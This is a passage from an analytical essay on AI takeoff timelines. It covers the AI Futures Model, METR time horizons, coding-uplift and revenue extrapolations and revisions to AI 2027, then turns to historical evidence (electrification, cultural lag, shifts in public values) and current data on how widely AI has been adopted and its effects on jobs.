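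In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating part of AI research. This loop is now the most disputed part of timeline models. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

### How the AI Futures Model works

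The AI Futures Project introduced its current model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The main steps are:

1. *Effective compute* combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software. If a better method reaches the same capability with half the chips, effective compute doubles for anyone who keeps all the chips running.
2. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding. The milestone here is the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
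3. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, until they run short of computing power for them. How much they learn from each experiment depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. AI's taste improves along with effective compute.
4. More and better experiments make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.
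5. An AI that does all the coding and also has the taste of the best human researchers is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). With further progress it becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

Since August the model has also included the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The modellers measure AI's research taste against the spread among human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo assumes that AI's taste rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Eli Lifland assumes 2.3. If taste follows a bell curve, a researcher better than 999 in 1,000 others is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. At the 2025 pace, AI would therefore go from average to that level in about twelve months on Kokotajlo's figure and about sixteen on Lifland's. Both modellers estimate that a top researcher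 gets roughly four times as much out of the same experiments as an average one.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

To date the Automated Coder, the original model extrapolated METR's time horizons. With a constant doubling time, the calculation is

**time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)**

In February 2026, METR estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 hour and 3 minutes. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about 10.9 times. At four months per doubling, that would take 44 months, until autumn 2029. The table gives the result for other assumptions, including doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.

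| Required 80% horizon | First doubling takes | Every doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 4 months | autumn 2029 | spring 2028 |
| 1 year of work | 5.5 months | early 2031 | spring 2029 |
| 3 years of work | 4 months | spring 2030 | summer 2028 |
| 3 years of work | 5.5 months | autumn 2031 | summer 2029 |

Kokotajlo moved from the assumptions in the bottom row to those in the top row in one update. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster trend, and the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If the doubling time stays constant, those two changes bring the date forward by about two years. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but the shorter required horizon was a judgement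 about what a company would need before it could do without its engineers.

Shrinking doubling times matter more than either change. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 40 months in total, so the horizon would pass any length by mid-2029. Tripling the requirement then delays the date by only two months, compared with six when the doubling time is constant.

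There is some reason to expect the doubling time to shrink. A person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task takes many new skills. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But three figures are weak evidence for a curve that goes to infinity, and they could equally reflect a burst of spending. In Redwood Research's copy of the same post, Greenblatt considers slightly faster-than-exponential growth plausible over the following two years. He also expects horizons to lose most of their meaning once the 80% horizon passes a month, and both requirements in the table are far longer than that.

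Tasks inside AI companies are also harder for AI than METR's test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures on everyday work at OpenAI and Google to calculate that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months per doubling. An Automated Coder would come that much later if real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point. The delay would be longer if real-work horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam found for OpenAI between June and October. The internal figures are also biased, because researchers choose which tasks to hand to AI. But a company deciding whether to fire its engineers cares about the messy work, so the internal horizon seems closer to what the milestone requires.

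### Coding uplift and revenue

The modellers share some of these doubts. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they concede that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon, and they add two other ways to estimate when one will arrive.

The one they trust most uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

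The required level is less of a problem here. If an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, the date would be only three and a half months later. The present uplift affects the date far more. METR's trial with developers gave estimates between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, and an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

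The doubling time is even less reliable. It comes largely from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Taken literally, these figures mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about three and a half months, because the model in the later survey was unusually far above the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to colleagues. The modellers point out that the growth rate would not change much if staff exaggerated to the same degree in both surveys. However, the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise could come from the change of method.

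The remaining anchor is revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index has recently risen about 15 points a year. The modellers extrapolate this relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue now rises five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue reflects what customers find useful, but it also depends on much besides capability. For example, a company could raise its revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would bring the forecast date closer while slowing the research.

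All three methods gave nearly the same date for Kokotajlo, who became somewhat more confident as a result. This agreement deserves only modest weight, because one person chose the inputs for all three and the modellers admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland also saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing the inputs for the full one.

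### From *AI 2027* to the November forecast

The group's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in capabilities had moved to 2028 by publication, and others on the team expected it later.

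People can check a story that has dates and numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They got 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August, the group's overall range was 70 to 90%. Such checks are rare. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against, and they want influential models to get the same adversarial testing as climate models.

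The forecasts for the Automated Coder moved as follows.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Brendan Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The dates in the top row, by contrast, came from a shift toward later forecasts. When the AI Futures Project introduced the new model in December 2025, it put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the modellers now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

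Even in August, the forecasters disagreed more widely than their medians showed. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted the model's output. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes, having rightly done the same with the *AI 2027* model. Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%.

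METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. From METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. The arithmetic is roughly that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra 0.9. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, a reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches 1.7 only around April 2027, so reality was about five months ahead of the scenario. In the August grading, AI's contribution to research had still been far behind the scenario. A measure that can shift this much in three months is hard to estimate, and forecasts based on it will be unstable too.

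This result was unlikely under the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model's parameter values and structure but reached no strong conclusion. One leading candidate is how the model treats coding when AI is close to automating it fully. That would fit with the December revision, which pushed the dates back partly by assuming smaller speedups at that stage.

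On 10 November they published new dates for SAR from several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's research speedup per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks at each level of automation, extended | late 2027 |
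| Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended | mid-2028 |

To get the February date, the modellers ran the model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs that matched the inferred speedup. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the taste of an average researcher in September 2026. By Kokotajlo's figure, going from average to top taste takes about twelve months of progress at the 2025 pace. At 1.9 times that pace, it takes roughly six and a half months and ends in late March 2027. Further automation during those months brings the date forward to February. When the modellers also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining runs accelerated less steeply.

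Filtering the runs assumes that the model is sound and the surprise was just an unlikely outcome. When the model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, the possibility that the model is wrong deserves at least as much attention. Discarding most of its runs doesn't make a wrong model more reliable. The straight-line extrapolations avoid this problem, and most of them also give dates in 2027, which supports the forecast better than the February figure does.

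They still share inputs, since most depend on either METR's partly redacted assessment or Anthropic's reports about itself. METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If 80% of that gain came from AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, and there would be little reason to revise the August forecasts. All the forecasters nonetheless concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. Their expected dates for TED-AI ranged from September 2027 to September 2028, according to a chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

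People who extrapolate trends have also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed projections from March 2025 of where AI would be by the end of 2026 if trends simply continued, and found that AI had already surpassed them. That record is a reason to take early arrival dates seriously, though it provides little evidence about a feedback loop that has only just begun to show up in the data.

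### When software progress runs away

Davidson's simple model gives superintelligence in about a year only if software can keep accelerating its own improvement without extra chips. Whether it can depends on the returns to software research, measured by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles once. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is greater than 1.

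To see why, imagine that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the easy ideas are gone, and the next doubling of efficiency requires more work. Cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before:

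- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and progress is fast but steady.
- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the acceleration dies out.

Crossing the threshold does not guarantee a sudden explosion. If the first doubling takes six months, that doubling and all later ones would together take less than 21 months when *r* is 2, and about 55 months when *r* is 1.2. Physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, but a planner would notice the difference long before then.

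Estimating *r* requires knowing how fast both software efficiency and research input have grown. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective estimates that efficiency has grown about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. Research input is much harder to measure, since it combines more people, better people and more computing power for experiments. *r* is about 1.6 if research input has doubled every year, and about 2.7 if it has grown by only 50% a year. Both values are above 1, which seems to favour a runaway.

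But those figures assume that AI researchers can replace every kind of research input, including computing power. Cotra points out that companies kept up their old pace by adding both staff and computing power as ideas became harder to find. AI researchers would add only to the staff.

### Too few chips for the experiments

In Karthik Tadepalli's formula for software progress, research labour has an exponent of 0.55. With computing power fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The runaway condition becomes stricter, because *r* has to be above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. An *r* of 1.6 no longer meets it, but 2.7 still does. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on whether research input has grown by 50% or by 100% a year, and nobody has measured that growth well enough to say.

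The formula may still overstate how much AI labour can speed up research. It lets labour substitute for computing power without limit, so a thousandfold increase in researchers on the same chips would make research about 45 times as fast. If every idea needs a minimum amount of computing power to test, the gain would level off much sooner.

People who expect runaway progress reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. *ai 2027*, a wiki page that preserves passages from Astral Codex Ten, contains a version of this reply. About half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If that half went ten times as fast while computing power stayed the same, overall progress would be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but sceptics dispute the assumption that algorithms could improve ten times as fast without more chips to test them on. A stronger reply is that more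 efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for those whose value shows only at the largest scale.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the claim of large AI speedups by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress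 only 10 to 12% faster.

However, OpenAI asked respondents about keeping the newest AI rather than going back to GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution, so 1.3 is too low for AI's total effect. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much. Even so, the survey is a problem for anyone who relies on the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. People seem to give much lower estimates when asked what they would trade away.

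Tadepalli also cites evidence from Google. Its published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic, yet its newest public models have caught up with the leaders. If AI's help with research were already determining which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google also has an enormous supply of chips and its unreleased models may still trail.

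### Tasks that resist automation

Computing power is one example of what the economist Charles Jones and others call a *weak link*, a part of a process that holds back the rest. Computers have made arithmetic many millions of times cheaper, but economic output has not grown in proportion, because most work needs more than arithmetic. Similarly, a few slow tasks could limit the pace of AI research even if the other tasks become much faster.

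Tasks that stay slow limit the overall speedup until few of them remain, and then the limit rises abruptly. If a tenth of the work stays slow, the maximum speedup is tenfold. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the maximum rises to 20-fold, and if only a hundredth remains, it rises to 100-fold. Going from 99% automation to full automation would thus matter more than all the automation before it. These weak links are a good reason to expect modest speedups for longer than enthusiasts do, but not to expect the later stages to be gradual.

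The AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task at least as well as people. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. The modellers chose this because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. They are probably right about coding, since a computer can check so much of it, but the case is less clear for research taste. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste, but those tasks had verifiable answers, and many research decisions do not.

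ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, tried a version of the model that splits taste in two. One part is judging whether a result from a small experiment will carry over to a large model. AI can practise this, because the large run eventually shows who was right. The other is judging whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which nobody can grade quickly. When both kinds of judgement improve at Kokotajlo's rate of three standard deviations per year of 2025-style progress, the model gives TED-AI in June 2027. When the hard-to-grade kind improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. A sixfold cut in the rate of learning thus costs 20 months, because the rest of the research keeps accelerating. The delay would be longer if some kinds of judgement hardly improved at all.

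The step from SAR to TED-AI may involve bottlenecks that no research team can remove from inside a laboratory. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that it will then master medicine, management or law. To master these fields, AI might need data that exist only once hospitals and firms use it, and they may be slow to adopt it. METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings have no bearing on this part of the dispute. The November forecasts give no reason for someone who already expected progress to stall after SAR to change that view.

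In August, Halstead adjusted for obstacles of this kind by giving a 25% chance that the takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI cannot take less than six months, even if the model predicts a faster one. Halstead also capped the length of some takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. If AI also speeds up chip production, the shortage of computing power would be temporary, and takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely.

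The gap between June 2027 and February 2029 matters less to the funder with a fifteen-year training programme than to the modellers. With a ten-year lock-in delay, the window would close in 2037 or 2039, and the students would be too late either way. The programme makes sense if weak links hold for a decade or more, or if the lock-in delay is much longer than the takeoff.

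## Evidence from history and adoption on how slowly societies adjust

The funder's students could still be useful after an early takeoff if people need decades to work out how to live with AI and nothing is locked in meanwhile. In the adjustment scenario, that period lasts 20 to 50 years. No society has yet adjusted to transformative AI, so the figure has to come from earlier technologies and from past changes in law and opinion. Data on AI cover little more than the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

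### Electricity in American factories

Arguments that societies adjust slowly usually start with electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post about the economist Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories at the turn of the twentieth century. Devine (1983) found that steam engines supplied around 80%. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% of the drive in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

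Productivity growth sped up late in this process. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a pause of about three decades in which manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, this ratio grew by more than 5% a year. Ten years of 5% growth add about 63%, more than the 35% added by thirty years of 1% growth. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, so the cause was probably something that most manufacturers had in common.

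The usual estimate that productivity lagged by two to four decades comes from this record, and much of the range reflects the choice of starting date. The surge began about 35 years after the first factory motor but only about 20 years after 1900, when motors were starting to spread.

Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts. Before the 1920s, owners who bought motors often used each one to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines. This *group drive* left most of the layout unchanged. The larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories,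 arrange the machines in the order of the work, and shut down one department without stopping the rest. But it rarely paid to scrap a working factory for these advantages, so many owners waited until they were building a new one anyway.

Cheap power and expensive labour also mattered. The price of electricity fell substantially in real terms during the First World War, partly because utilities had escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which David and Wright connect with the end of mass immigration from Europe. They attribute the surge to the combination of new factories and a new labour market. The lag might have been quite different if Congress had kept immigration open or the towns had kept control of the utilities, which is a reason not to assume the same lag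 for every technology.

### Faster change where power was cheap

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea that factories needed decades to reorganise. It uses census data on industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940. In the early years, utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost, so only factories near a hydroelectric plant had cheap electricity. Because cheap power matters more to energy-intensive industries, the study measures the productivity gap between those industries and the rest, and compares the gap in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with the gap in other counties.

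Energy-intensive industries near the hydropower plants had already begun to pull ahead by 1900. By 1920, their productivity relative to industries that used little energy had grown 10% more than in places without hydropower. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries also had more capital and a different mix of occupations, so they were reorganising as well as saving on fuel. The gains appeared only after electricity arrived, which counts against the explanation that places with hydropower had other advantages.

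When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long lag between electrification and higher productivity, but productivity rose quickly where electricity was cheap. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) used records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and likewise found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

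Much of the national delay, then, was probably firms waiting for electricity to become worth buying. For AI, the equivalent of cheap power would be a system good and reliable enough to be worth using in an ordinary firm. Once such a system exists, almost any firm with an internet connection can buy it the same day, without waiting for a power line. Electrification may therefore be a better precedent for firms reorganising in about ten years than in forty. It is much weaker evidence about how long laws and values take to change.

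### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when each of 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than two decades for personal computers and mobile phones.

The average falls within the 20-to-50-year range, but it measures something different, which is how long a technology took to arrive in a country. It includes many poor countries that got electricity or the telephone long after places near the inventors did. Chatbots, by contrast, reached most of the world within months. Because the trend is downward, an average over two centuries is also a poor guide to the next technology.

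Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A technology can therefore arrive everywhere quickly and still take a long time to change much in most places.

### Rules that change after the tools do

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term *cultural lag* in 1922. He distinguished a society's material culture (its tools, machines and buildings) from the rules and habits people build around it. Material culture usually changes first, and the two are mismatched until the rules and habits catch up.

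Industrial accidents were one of Ogburn's main examples. In a workshop with hand tools, it made some sense that an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. In a factory with moving machinery, accidents were frequent and often nobody's fault, and courts could rule that workers had accepted the risk when they took the job. This mismatch lasted for decades before American states began to replace lawsuits with automatic compensation. Wisconsin passed the first lasting state law in 1911, and Mississippi was the last state to follow, in 1948.

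Germany, however, had passed its accident insurance law in 1884, 27 years before Wisconsin. German factories used much the same machines, and the difference in timing was due to politics. Ogburn's theory gives a plausible order of events but no standard length for the lag. Measuring the lag requires deciding when the rules had caught up, which is seldom obvious.

Regulation can also come before widespread adoption. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, when only about one European firm in seven used AI. Legislators who act that early have to guess what they are regulating, so their first law may need years of revision.

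### How public values change

Public values seldom change as quickly as laws, which can change in a single session of parliament. Values change either because people change their minds or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. These two processes have very different maximum speeds.

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a well-measured case of people changing their minds. In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise such marriages. Support reached 53% in 2011 and 71% in 2023, then slipped to 68% by 2025. Generational turnover alone can't explain the whole rise to 71%. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly 45% of the adult population is new after 27 years. Even if all of these newcomers had been in favour, support would have risen to only about 60 to 65% unless others changed their minds. Surveys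 by the Pew Research Center also found that support among baby boomers rose from about a third in 2001 to about half in 2019.

The classic evidence for generational replacement comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. From 1970, surveys in six Western European countries asked people to pick the two most important of four national goals: order, stable prices, more say in government, and free speech. Inglehart called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in 1970, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly more numerous. Each birth cohort's answers fluctuated a little, for instance when inflation was high, but did not shift steadily in one direction as the cohort aged. Most of the change therefore came from younger generations replacing older ones.

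Technology does little to speed up the replacement of one generation by the next. If adult life lasts 60 years and ages are evenly spread, a third of the adult population is new after 20 years, half after 30 and five-sixths after 50. If 20% of today's adults hold a view and 80% of new adults will hold it, support reaches 40% after 20 years, 50% after 30 and 70% after 50. This arithmetic may be the best basis for the 20-to-50-year range, but it applies only to values that people rarely change as adults.

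Nobody yet knows which kind of value matters most for AI. People might revise their views on whether a computer should be allowed to grade exams after a few good or bad experiences. Their views on whether an AI can be a friend, own property or deserve rights may depend much more on what they grew up with. No survey has followed those views long enough to tell.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known attempt to apply this kind of history to AI is an essay by two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, both of which changed a great deal. They divide the path from invention to transformation into four stages, a finer version of RAND's three, which Narayanan has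 since illustrated with software:

1. *Methods and capabilities.* Researchers build models that are better at writing code.
2. *Products.* Companies turn the models into coding agents that programmers can use.
3. *Early adoption.* Programmers learn by trial and error what the agents are good for.
4. *Adaptation.* Firms, professions and legislators reorganise around the new tools. Many firms might, for example, stop buying standard software and have their own staff produce it with agents.

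A better model speeds up the first stage more than the others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. The obstacle is an institution that can't reform itself, and better software would not change that.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun, even in software engineering. Narayanan relied on the example of factories, whose redesign for electric power he said took 40 years. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, that figure looks too long for places with cheap power.

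Narayanan's newer argument is about reliability, which rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in models from three leading companies, while their accuracy rose dramatically. Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time get the same score on standard tests but can differ in reliability. If one always succeeds at seven kinds of task and always fails at three others, a firm can hand over the seven without checking the work. If the other fails at random on three attempts in ten, someone has to check everything it does. This is a real reason for firms to delay adoption, but AI companies can work on reliability, so it seems unlikely to account for a delay of several decades.

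Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though a footnote conceded that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct unless some discontinuity occurred, such as self-improvement. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November isn't yet the discontinuity Narayanan had in mind, but it makes the exception harder to dismiss.

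*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This reasoning is sound, because someone who expects an ordinary technology and someone who expects a sudden transformation in 2030 can both predict a fairly quiet 2026. A quiet year therefore does little to show which of them is right.

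### How widely people and firms use AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024 and about 55% a year later. Firms adopted AI more slowly. According to the US Census Bureau, fewer than 4% of American firms used it to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and just under 10% did in August 2025. These figures are more than a year old and the current ones are surely higher, but the gap between people and firms is informative because employees can use a chatbot without asking anyone, and their firm may not have changed at all.

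In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures measure access and curiosity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

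Use of the reasoning models rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically with GPT-5, which weakens the argument a little. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as a success for patient product design, but it also shows that one software update could change a habit that had looked like a slow human barrier. The same isn't true of redesigning a hospital or a tax office, which no vendor can do overnight.

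Experts outside the AI companies also expect wide use to come soon. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) surveyed a non-random sample of 386 technology experts. Within ten years, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems, while 13% thought that would take 20 to 30 years. But 45% expected people to be only a little resilient, or not resilient at all, to these changes. Many of these experts evidently expect AI to spread faster than people can get used to it.

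### How far work has been reorganised

Software engineering should be among the first professions to change deeply, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) cites research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, who wrote about eight times as many lines of code with AI agents but released only 30% more software.

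Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by dividing engineers' work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for the result. AI has greatly sped up the writing but hardly sped up the rest. Narayanan estimates that writing is perhaps a third of the work. If it took no time, engineers could produce at most 50% more in the same hours, so a gain of 30% is about what one would expect. The same arithmetic applies to weak links in AI research.

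The 30% is a crude measure because releases vary in size. Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than their evidence when they argue that better AI will not automate the other two layers. The data show that people still do that work, but this partly reflects what AI could do when the researchers collected the data. Their second argument is that societies can insist on human accountability whatever AI can do, but that makes slow change partly a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is a recommendation as well as a prediction.

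Productivity statistics are even harder to interpret. In an early 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues report that gains on particular tasks had not appeared in aggregate economic data, and they cite a study of Danish workers that found minimal effects through early 2024. One explanation is the *productivity J-curve*, an economy-wide version of the early dip at Meta. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI for a year. Its output falls, and measured productivity drops because the statistics don't count the new procedures as output. Flat statistics therefore can't distinguish a technology early in its J-curve from one that will never raise productivity much.

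### Jobs

If firms were reorganising around AI, the change should appear in their hiring before it appears in their output. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline has another cause.

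The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising rapidly, and firms that expect a slowdown tend to stop recruiting beginners first. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs removes only part of this problem, because the technology companies that employ many exposed workers had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

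Few layoffs so far have a clear link to AI. New York State asks companies to tick a box when automation contributes to a mass layoff. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies might under-report. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had already put to use.

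Layoffs may be the wrong thing to count, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which AI affects employment by slowing hiring, and an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Slower hiring can greatly reduce employment without anyone being laid off. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 23% in five years. The early data are consistent with the start of such a decline, but also with AI having only a small effect.

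### Whether capable AI could deploy itself

Much of the historical lag came from the work people had to do to adapt to a new technology, such as redesigning factories for electric motors. A capable AI might do the equivalent work itself. It could map how a firm handles its orders, write the software to connect old systems, train the staff and learn on the job. Sarma and colleagues add that rivalry between firms and between states would push them to adopt it quickly. If so, current adoption figures are a poor guide to what happens after TED-AI arrives, since they describe tools that still need people to fit them in.

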